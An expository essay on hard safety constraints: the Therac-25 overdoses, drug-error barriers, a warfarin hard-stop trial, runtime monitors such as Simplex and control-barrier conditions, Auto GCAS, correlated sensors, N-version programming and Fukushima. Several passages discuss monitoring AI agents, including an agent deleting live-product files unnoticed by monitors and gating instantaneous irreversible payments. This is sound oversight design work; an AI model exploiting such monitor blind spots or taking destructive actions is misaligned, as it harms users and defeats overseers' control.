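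AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, saying that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$ and the wrong mode at $4 \times 10^{-9}$, without justifying either figure. The company's quality manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, meaning hours of use. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over that time would show only that dangerous failures occur less than once in 900 hours.

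A normal treatment delivers about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation used at the time. The doses in the accidents are estimates.

| Accident | Estimated dose, in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000 | Patient lost a breast and the use of her arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Patient died of cancer, but would have needed a new hip |
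| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably lower than in 1987 | Lasting skin injury, repaired by surgery |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Patient became paralysed and died five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Patient died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Patient, already terminally ill, died in April |

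In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If the operator finished the correction within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The software did not check that the two matched. The fault appeared only when someone typed fast, so operators were unlikely to trigger it until they had practice. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the fault appeared there.

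The operator saw only the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading that showed far too small a dose. The reading was low because the sensors that measured the dose could not cope with so intense a beam. In the first Tyler accident, she pressed the "P" key to proceed, as operators normally did when the machine paused. The patient was getting up to fetch help when the second dose hit him. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day, and the intercom was broken.

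A different mistake caused the last accident at Yakima. While the machine was being set up, the program added one to a counter several hundred times, and it checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could hold nothing above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, with the turntable still in the aiming position, and the beam came on at full strength. AECL repaired the program by setting the counter to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

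### The fault that blew fuses

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same editing fault in the centre's Therac-20. Its fuses and circuit breakers tended to trip whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem would disappear for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries triggered the fault that had killed patients in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault had never hurt anyone.

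This is unusually good evidence for hardware interlocks, because the same software error led to deaths on the Therac-25 but only blown fuses on the Therac-20. The comparison covers only the Tyler fault, since Leveson and Turner do not report that the Therac-20 had the Yakima one. It also undermines the argument from a good service record. The Therac-20's record showed that the whole machine was safe, but AECL reused some of its software without the circuits that had made the software's errors harmless. The interlocks had concealed those errors, and nobody understood why the fuses were blowing until patients had died on the Therac-25.

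Leveson and Turner caution against blaming the accidents on any one cause. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. AECL then announced that its modifications had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns a few months later, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose, partly because of that figure. AECL also told them it knew of no similar injuries. A prompt investigation of the first accident might have prevented the other five, even without interlocks.

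The final repairs included a circuit that worked independently of the software and stopped the beam after a single pulse that was too strong. AECL also fitted a separate sensor for the turntable's position and blocked the beam when the turntable was in the aiming position or between positions. An FDA official, Edward Miller, wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new protections would prevent catastrophic results even if some remained.

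Looking back after 30 years, Leveson (2017) reports in *The Therac-25* that radiotherapy overdoses have continued with other machines and that engineers still replace hardware protections with software. Leveson adds that almost all accidents involving software come from mistaken requirements, not from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. Interlocks also protect only against the hazards their requirements cover, so one that checks the turntable will not stop a machine from accurately delivering the wrong prescription.

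### From warnings to barriers

Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors inject into a vein. If someone injects it into the fluid around the spinal cord by mistake, it nearly always kills the patient over days or weeks, and no treatment reverses the damage. The mistake is easy to make because some patients also need other drugs injected into the spine, and the syringes can look alike. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that campaigns against drug errors, counts more than 140 known deaths.

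For decades, the main defence against injecting vincristine into the spine was a warning. *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors* (Noble and Donaldson) describes a problem that had resisted solution for nearly 40 years, and lists the lack of robust physical designs among the reasons. The FDA (2021) twice strengthened the warnings on vincristine and related drugs, then began removing the instructions for preparing them in a syringe, finishing by April 2022. The labels now tell staff to prepare the drugs only in infusion bags. A bag is hard to confuse with a spinal syringe because it holds much more liquid than anyone would inject into a spine, and staff hang it up and run it through a tube.

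ISMP, which had recommended minibags since 2001, reports no case of vincristine given by the wrong route from a minibag. In a 2021 ISMP survey cited by the Joint Commission (2023), which accredits American hospitals, 94% of hospitals reported full compliance. The absence of reported cases is encouraging but does not establish an error rate, because nobody has published a count of minibag doses alongside it and hospitals may not report every error. It is easy to see how the bag prevents the mistake, and this is a better reason for confidence than the absence of reports.

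A bag alone does not make the wrong connection impossible. For many years, manufacturers used the same fitting, the Luer connector, for both veins and spines. A newer design called NRFit has a different shape, so a syringe prepared for a vein does not fit the spinal needle (NHS England, *Transition to NRFit connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures*, 2024). A hospital in Adelaide was already developing incompatible connectors in 2002 (*Medication safety in acute care in Australia*). Hospitals in England had until January 2025 to change over, and Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) has given its hospitals until November 2027.

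The HSE's *Implementation of NRFit™* (2025) cites a review that found 133 reported mix-ups between spinal and intravenous lines from 1999 to 2019, in which 26 patients died. The HSE also examined 20 recent Irish incidents in which staff had connected a drug to the wrong line, and judged that NRFit connectors might have prevented seven. Some hospital procedures cannot use the new connectors yet because no suitable product exists. In those cases, NHS England's *National Patient Safety Alert* allows a hospital to keep the old connectors if it assesses the risk and reviews the exception every year.

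Potassium chloride kills more quickly. Patients who are short of potassium need it diluted and given slowly, because a concentrated dose injected into a vein can stop the heart. Hospital wards used to stock small containers of the concentrate, which nurses could mistake for the salt water used to dilute other drugs. From the late 1990s, safety bodies in several countries advised hospitals to keep the concentrate in the pharmacy and send ready-diluted bags to the wards, so that nurses would have no concentrate to pick up by mistake. The evidence for this change is weaker than for minibags, because it comes largely from voluntary accident reports, and the number of reports may fall for other reasons.

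Both barriers work only at the step where they are applied. A spinal connector controls which syringe staff can attach, but not which drug they put in it. The connectors may not help if someone draws up the wrong vial, according to *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid*, a 2026 case report about another drug that is dangerous in the spine. Pharmacy staff still handle potassium after it is moved off the wards.

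In August 2026, staff at a Nashville hospital injected potassium phosphate instead of anaesthetic into the spines of four patients having joint replacements. At least one was left paralysed (Fox News, *Nashville hospital medication error leaves at least 1 patient paralyzed*, 2026). The hospital traced the mix-up to its pharmacy (Kraus, *One week after drug mix-up caused catastrophic complications in 4 patients*, 2026). It then added safeguards that some specialists already considered standard (Kraus, *Nashville hospital adds pharmacy safeguards after drug mix-up*, 2026).

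### The alert that worked too well

Hospitals can also build barriers into the software that doctors use to order drugs. Most such software only shows a warning, and doctors see so many that they dismiss most of them. A *hard stop* blocks the order instead. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial of a hard stop in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. They and their colleagues ran the trial at two Philadelphia hospitals and first published it in 2010.

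The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners to the new alert or to the existing practice, a warning call from a pharmacist. The alert blocked the order for the second drug and instructed the prescriber to stop the first, or to call the pharmacy if the antibiotic was urgent. Prescribers could also override it by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did seven times. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called it a "nearly" hard stop.

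An alert counted as a success if the prescriber did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%). In the comparison group, the software recorded 148 orders that would have set off the alert, and 20 of them (13.5%) counted as successes. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

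The university's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the prescribers was ethical. It later stopped the trial early because four patients in the alert group got a drug late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, went back to having pharmacists telephone.

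If prescribers had responded to the 194 alerts as the comparison group did, about 26 would have been successes instead of 111. The alert therefore produced roughly 85 more successes, or about 21 for each delay. Whether that benefit outweighed the harm depends on how often the two drugs together cause serious bleeding and how often a delay causes a clot or an infection, and the trial measured neither. Strom and Schinnar accept that the balance is unclear. The count of successes was also flawed, because it could include prescribers who gave up on a drug the patient needed.

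The board had to weigh four delays it could see against bleeding that the alert may have prevented in patients nobody could identify. Drug regulators face the same difficulty when they approve a medicine that kills a few identifiable people and saves a larger number whom nobody can name. Some readers will still think the board was too cautious, since nobody had come to harm.

### When stopping treatment is also dangerous

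An invariant is useful only if, in every situation, at least one available action satisfies it. Engineers usually ensure this by giving the system a safe state. A radiotherapy machine is safe for a few minutes with its beam off, so an interlock can switch off the beam at the slightest doubt. But leaving it off for months would harm the patient, because the tumour keeps growing. When the FDA asked hospitals in February 1987 to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, it still let doctors use the machine for individual patients whose need outweighed the risk.

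A patient may have both a dangerous clot and an infection that only the antibiotic will cure. One rule forbids giving warfarin and the antibiotic together, and two equally reasonable rules forbid leaving the clot or the infection untreated. No action satisfies all three, so the doctor has to compare probabilities. If $p$ is the chance that the combination causes a fatal bleed, and $q$ is the chance that the patient dies because a drug is withheld, then giving both is better when $p$ is less than $q$. If $p$ is 2% and $q$ is 5%, a strict ban on the combination would add three deaths for every 100 such patients.

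The rules about spinal vincristine do not create this conflict, because no patient needs vincristine in the spine. Likewise, no patient needs an X-ray-strength electron beam without the target and filter. Forbidding these things adds some expense and inconvenience but deprives no patient of treatment. Potassium falls between the two cases. Nobody should receive the concentrate undiluted, but some patients need potassium urgently, so a hospital that removes the concentrate from its wards has to make sure diluted bags arrive in time.

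A common compromise is to block the order but let a doctor override the block for a good reason. This turns the invariant into a strong default whose value depends on how people use the override. On some days, one clinic's Therac-25 reported about 40 dose-rate faults, nearly all harmless. Operators there and elsewhere had learned to press "P" and carry on.

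## Monitors that keep a system within fixed limits

An interlock on a radiotherapy machine only has to check the turntable's position before the beam comes on. A flight-control program issues many commands a second, and whether each is dangerous depends on the aeroplane's speed, height and attitude at that moment. The program is also too complex to verify completely. Engineers can still enforce an invariant on it by adding a *runtime monitor*, a simpler, thoroughly checked component that overrides the program before it crosses a limit.

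### A simple backup for a complex controller

In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described *Simplex*, a well-known design of this kind. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch between them.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. The order must be right, and users would like the result quickly. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns a time limit, the slow program sorts the list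 instead. The result is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program contains. If the slow program takes ten seconds and the time limit is one second, the longest wait is little more than eleven seconds.

A rudder command cannot be checked in the same way, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is for the switch to reject any command that might take the system into a state the simple controller could not stabilise, and to allow the rest.

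*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes an early demonstration in which a cart moved back and forth along a track to keep a rod balanced on end. Developers could load untested control programs while the cart was running. If the rod leaned beyond a set limit, a simple controller took over. The limit was well within the range where that controller could still keep the rod from falling.

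Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing wrote for the aeroplane. Its secondary controller uses methods that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aeroplane within the range of conditions that the older methods can handle.

The guarantee holds only if a fault in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the switch, and if the simple controller always runs on time. The simple controller must also work despite every fault the designers assumed could occur, and the guarantee does not cover faults they did not think of.

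### When the switch has to act

A state is *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The complex controller may stay in charge only if every state it could reach before the simple controller takes effect is recoverable. Being safe now is not enough. In Crenshaw's example, a model car 3 metres from a wall and heading for it at 3 metres per second has not yet crashed, but will hit the wall in one second.

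Suppose that the simple controller does nothing but brake, and that the brakes slow the car by $b = 3$ m/s². From 3 m/s, the car stops in $v^2/2b = 1.5$ metres, so at first sight there is plenty of room. But the monitor checks the car only every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to bite. During those $T = 0.3$ seconds, a faulty complex controller could be accelerating towards the wall at up to $a = 2$ m/s². The monitor's estimate of the distance may also be wrong by $e = 0.25$ metres. The monitor must therefore brake whenever the measured distance is less than

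$$D = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} + e.$$

The first two terms add up to the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop.

| Speed | Braking distance alone | Distance at which the monitor must brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.17 m | 1.07 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.67 m | 2.07 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.50 m | 3.40 m |
| 6 m/s | 6.00 m | 9.40 m |

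At 3 metres from the wall, Crenshaw's car is past the point where the monitor should have braked. The margin also prevents close parking, because the monitor would not let even a stationary car start moving within 40 centimetres of the wall.

The result is an invariant because the calculation uses no statistics about the complex controller. It does depend on the figures for the brakes, the delay and the measurement error. If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as strong, the car needs 5.56 metres to stop from 3 m/s, and a monitor set for a dry floor will act more than two metres too late.

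A monitor that has to infer danger from noisy readings needs extra time to detect it reliably. In an illustrative example from Nagaraj and Lee's *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), an AI agent that trades for a bank begins to drift towards a borrowing limit, which it would reach in 20 seconds. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, the monitors detect the drift and react in about three and a half seconds. With a reading every 30 seconds, the same calculation gives a delay of over 17 minutes, so the monitoring is useless however accurate each reading is.

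### A limit that tightens gradually

A Simplex switch passes control from one controller to the other in a single step. A *control-barrier condition* is the continuous version, in which the monitor restricts the complex controller more and more as the system nears the limit. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the system's state that is positive when the state is safely recoverable and zero at the boundary. The monitor then allows only commands for which

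$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin $h$ may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left of it. It follows that $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative.

For the car, ignoring delays and measurement errors, a suitable margin is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, $h = d - v^2/2b$. If $u$ is the acceleration that the complex controller requests, the condition becomes

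$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 3 m/s, the car may still accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s² when it is 6 metres from the wall. At 4.5 metres it may hold its speed but not increase it, at 3 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 1.5 metres it must brake fully. A larger $\alpha$ lets the car brake later and harder.

The method works only if, in every state with $h \ge 0$, at least one available command satisfies the condition. Full braking always does so here, because it keeps $h$ constant. A poor choice of $h$ can break the guarantee. If the engineers used only the distance to the wall as $h$ and set $\alpha$ to 2, a car 3 metres from the wall at 6 m/s would satisfy the condition, although it needs 6 metres to stop. School physics gives the right function for a car, but for an aeroplane or a walking robot, finding one that is neither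 wrong nor far too restrictive is often the hardest part of the work.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists divide requirements into safety properties and liveness properties. A *safety property* requires that nothing bad ever happens, for example that a car never hits a wall. If a system violates it, the violation shows up after a finite time and nothing later can undo it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the car reaches its parking space. No record of the car's movements so far can prove a violation, because the car might still get there.

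*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps a program has taken so far and can only halt the program when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor cannot wait for a later step to correct a violation, because the program might stop before taking that step. It must halt every unacceptable run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that the only rules it can enforce exactly are therefore safety properties.

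If a shop accepts payment in advance, a monitor can stop the shop's program from doing anything else between taking a customer's money and delivering the goods. It cannot make the program deliver, because a program that takes the money and then does nothing has not yet taken a forbidden step. A monitor also cannot enforce some rules about secrets. Whether a program leaks a password can depend on what it would have done with a different password, which no single run can show.

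A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce every safety property. Suppose no user may wait more than ten seconds for a file. A violation is clear after ten seconds, but halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit were set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it. Nuclear engineers face the same problem with decay heat. "The fuel never goes an hour without cooling" is a safety property, but a monitor that could only switch things off would make matters worse, so the plant needs equipment that starts pumps. Simplex can also do more than halt, because its simple controller can act. Later researchers proved that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

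Schneider assumes in his proof that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor sees every relevant step. The second condition is easy to get wrong. For example, to enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file, engineers have to identify every way the program could send a message, including any deep in its code.

Halting is also easy to justify, but it stops useful work. A monitor that stopped every program before its first step would never let a forbidden step through, but nobody could use the programs. Schneider uses this extreme case to warn that a rule stricter than necessary also forbids harmless behaviour.

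### Reactors, airliners and fighter jets

A reactor's protection system is one of the simplest monitors in use. The operators and the control system together act as the complex controller, and the backup is the *trip*, an automatic shutdown that drops the control rods. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, distinguish the complexity inherent in a problem from the complexity of the program that solves it. Separating the protection system from the control system reduces both, because deciding when to shut down is a much smaller problem than running the plant.

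Engineers set a reactor's trip limit below the power level that damages fuel, to allow for delay and sensor error. If power could rise by 4 percentage points a second, the control rods took 1.5 seconds to have an effect and the sensors could read 2 points low, the limit would have to be at least 8 points below that level.

Airliners cannot shut down in flight, so their monitors restrict the pilot instead. Airbus introduced computerised *flight-envelope protection* on the A320 in 1988. In normal operation, when a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers let the angle between the wing and the airflow rise only to a safe maximum, so the wing does not stall. They also limit how far the aeroplane can bank and how strongly it can pull up. The Boeing 777 has corresponding limits, but a pilot can exceed them by pushing or pulling hard enough on the controls.

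There is a good argument for each approach. An Airbus pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick fully back at once, without having to feel for the edge of a stall. But in a rare emergency, a pilot might choose to overstress the aeroplane to survive, which a fixed limit prevents. Which approach saves more lives depends on how often each situation arises and how well pilots judge it. Both manufacturers' airliners have very good safety records, so accident rates do not show which approach is safer.

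The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has the clearest record of saving lives. Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, which protects the aircraft even though nobody can verify the pilot's behaviour in advance.

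The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two F-16 pilots died before the end of that year in the kind of crash the system is designed to prevent, and that it saved two others within four months of its introduction. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a later case in which the system pulled up an F-16 whose trainee pilot had passed out. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy is to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

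These saves are better evidence than most service records, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would almost certainly have died without the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The saves are too few to confirm that estimate, since even 12 successes without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system works at least 78% of the time.

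The designers also had to keep the system from interfering with pilots. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, so it has to act late. A fighter in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres while pulling out at five times the force of gravity, plus 125 metres for every second of delay. If the system acted two seconds early, it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

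In civil aviation, such designs are generally called *run-time assurance*, and the standard for them is ASTM International's F3269. It describes how a monitor and recovery functions can bound the behaviour of an aircraft function that is too complex for conventional certification. Aviation already mixed levels of assurance in a similar way. Sha mentions flight guidance software certified only to Level C that steers an autopilot certified to Level A.

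### Missing backups, faulty sensors and false alarms

A monitor is of little use when there is nothing safe to switch to, as with patients who are in danger with or without treatment. Crenshaw considers Simplex useless when engineers cannot separate the minimum that keeps a system safe from the extras that improve its performance. In a self-driving car, for instance, safety depends on recognising pedestrians, which is also the hardest task. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, still want outside checks on components that do such tasks, but concede that the checker may need AI to see the road.

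Every monitor depends on its sensors. In October 2008, one of the three air-data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 produced brief false readings that showed the wing at a dangerously steep angle. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Withdrawing the protection when sensors disagree is dangerous too. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The computers detected the conflicting readings and switched off the stall protection. The crew then stalled the aeroplane, and all 228 people aboard died.

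More sensors help only if their errors are independent. Nagaraj and Lee show that if each sensor has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$, the average of $N$ sensors has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

If the errors of each pair of sensors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five sensors reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of sensors can reduce it by more than half. Sensors can also all miss the same change. If all the monitors on an AI coding agent count how many files it deletes, and none records which files, they will not detect a switch from deleting scratch files to deleting files in the live product.

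A better response to unreliable sensors is for the system to stop, if stopping is safe. In Crenshaw's laboratory, model cars sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged where they were. Crenshaw rebuilt the system to identify cars correctly at least 99% of the time and to report how confident it was in each position. Cars then stopped when their position was too uncertain. The confidence reports matter more for safety than the improved accuracy, since a 1% error rate would be far too high on its own.

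A monitor can also do exactly what its designers intended and still cause or permit an accident, because they chose the wrong limit.

A cautious limit produces more false alarms, and these can outnumber real ones even when the monitor is quite accurate. Suppose a fighter comes close to hitting the ground once in 100,000 flying hours, and its monitor activates unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours. Pilots would experience 100 false activations for every real one, and many would want to turn the system off, much as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "P". Sudden pull-ups are also dangerous near other aircraft. If one false activation in 50 led to a crash, the monitor would cause two crashes for every one it prevented.

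Voting among several sensors reduces false alarms but somewhat raises the chance of missing a real danger. Suppose a reactor has four gauges. At any given moment, each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly showing danger and a 1 in 100 chance of being stuck at a normal reading.

| Gauges needed to shut down | Chance of a false shutdown | Chance of missing real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100 million |
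| Any two of four | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

Requiring two gauges makes false shutdowns hundreds of times rarer but missed dangers 400 times more likely. This can still be worthwhile, because each unnecessary shutdown interrupts the power supply and makes the plant rely on its cooling systems. Choosing between the two rows means comparing probabilities and consequences, so enforcing an invariant does not remove the need for calculated risk.

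### Actions that finish at once

All of these monitors need some time between the first sign of danger and the harm. A payment or a deleted database may allow none. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, prove a result about actions that are both instantaneous and irreversible. Suppose that an AI agent takes such an action at an average rate of $\Lambda$, and that nothing the monitors do changes this rate. The chance that it happens at least once in a period $T$ is then

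$$1 - e^{-\Lambda T},$$

however many monitors there are, however often they check, and whatever powers they have to intervene afterwards. An agent that would make a disastrous payment once in 1,000 days on average has a 31% chance of making one within a year, with or without monitoring.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only a change to the available actions can lower the risk. One option is to remove the action, for instance by taking away the agent's access to payments. Another is to delay it, for example with a settlement period or a confirmation step. If the bank holds every payment for ten minutes, and monitors catch and cancel 99% of the disastrous ones in that time, the yearly risk falls from 31% to about 0.4%.

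The mathematics is simple, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. The assumption excludes cases where there is some warning before the harm, so the result applies fully only when the harm itself is the first sign of danger. If an agent behaves oddly for an hour before making a disastrous payment, for example, a monitor that detects this and shuts the agent down does lower the risk.

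It also does not cover a monitor that every action must pass through. Schneider's monitor examines each step before the program takes it, so it can block an instantaneous action as easily as a slow one. Nagaraj and Lee count such a gate as prevention rather than monitoring. Their example is a trading desk that enforces a maximum order size at the gateway to the exchange, because nobody can undo an oversized trade once it has gone through. The gate only has to compare the size of the order with a fixed number, without detecting bad intentions or predicting what the agent will do next, and the agent can still make every trade below the cap.

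## How hard constraints fail

A cap on order size protects a bank only if every order passes through the gateway and the cap is low enough. Every hard constraint depends on conditions like these, and some of those conditions turn out to be false. In several well-known accidents, safeguards that engineers had counted as independent shared a weakness. In others, the equipment correctly enforced its designers' specification, but the specification was wrong. A constraint can also stop holding years after approval, when somebody changes the system or learns something new about its surroundings.

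### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a reactor's protection system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also stops the other, both fail together about once in 20,000 demands. Engineers often write the shared fraction as $\beta$. For two channels that each fail with probability $p$, the chance of losing both is

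$$\beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2.$$

As $p$ gets smaller, the first term soon outweighs the second.

| Each channel fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with 5% shared | Error from assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 6 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 | 500 times |

The more reliable the channels, the more misleading it is to assume they fail independently. An owner who makes that assumption and installs channels ten times as reliable expects a hundredfold gain but gets a tenfold one, and only if the fraction of faults the channels share stays at 5%. If the new channels have fewer faults of their own but the same shared ones, the owner gains almost nothing.

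Two computers that run the same program share close to 100% of their programming errors. One remedy is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write separate programs from one specification and the computers take a majority vote. Its supporters assumed that teams working apart would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

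Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they trusted. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

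The published counts also make it possible to work out how much voting would have helped, averaged over every possible choice of three programs.

| Arrangement | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| One program | 1 in 1,400 inputs |
| Three programs voting, if independent | 1 in 900,000 |
| Three programs voting, from the failures observed | 1 in 27,000 |

Voting would have cut failures about 19-fold, which is useful, but the reduction would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. The true benefit may have been somewhat larger than 19-fold. Each program had to produce 241 results per input, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any one of them was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input with different wrong answers, and comparing those answers would at least have revealed an error.

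About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, not only when an angle is zero. Programs from the two universities shared failures, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people make mistakes in the same places.

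Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend beyond this one small program. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers ran experiments and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

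Butler and Finelli also concluded that experiments can disprove independence between programs but cannot establish it at the level of reliability an airliner needs. Knight and Leveson could measure shared failures only because their programs failed fairly often. Suppose instead that three versions of a flight-control program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures. Testers might then assume independence and calculate a joint failure rate of three in 10 billion hours, which is over 300 times too low. To show that joint failures are rare enough, they would have to measure them directly, which would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

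Separate programs are more useful when the system can safely stop. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected itself, which was safe because the crew could land without it. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement between programs turned the signals red. This arrangement doesn't need a way to determine which program is right. It is dangerous only if both programs make the same mistake at the same time, so they still need to be somewhat independent.

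Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. There is reason to expect versions written by the same model to share mistakes, because they have something close to a single author.

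### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically and the emergency generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high reached the site, where the ground around reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level.

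The flood left only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators usable. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that carried heat away to the sea and submerged much of the switchgear that distributes electricity. Two air-cooled generators at reactors 1 to 4 did not need the pumps and stayed dry, but they could not supply power because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. Reactors 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, which left the operators without lights or most of their instruments. Within four days, the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 had melted.

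The plant had redundant generators, and the failure of any one of them after the earthquake would have done no harm. More generators in the same basements would not have helped against the flood. If a flood that high comes once in 1,000 years on average and always stops the cooling, it will melt a core at the same rate, however reliable the generators are. That rate is ten times the maximum commonly targeted for older reactors.

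Separation worked where the plant had it. The one surviving generator was air-cooled and stood on higher ground at reactor 6, and operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6. The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres up the coast, was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a tsunami about 13 metres high. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and all three reactors shut down safely.

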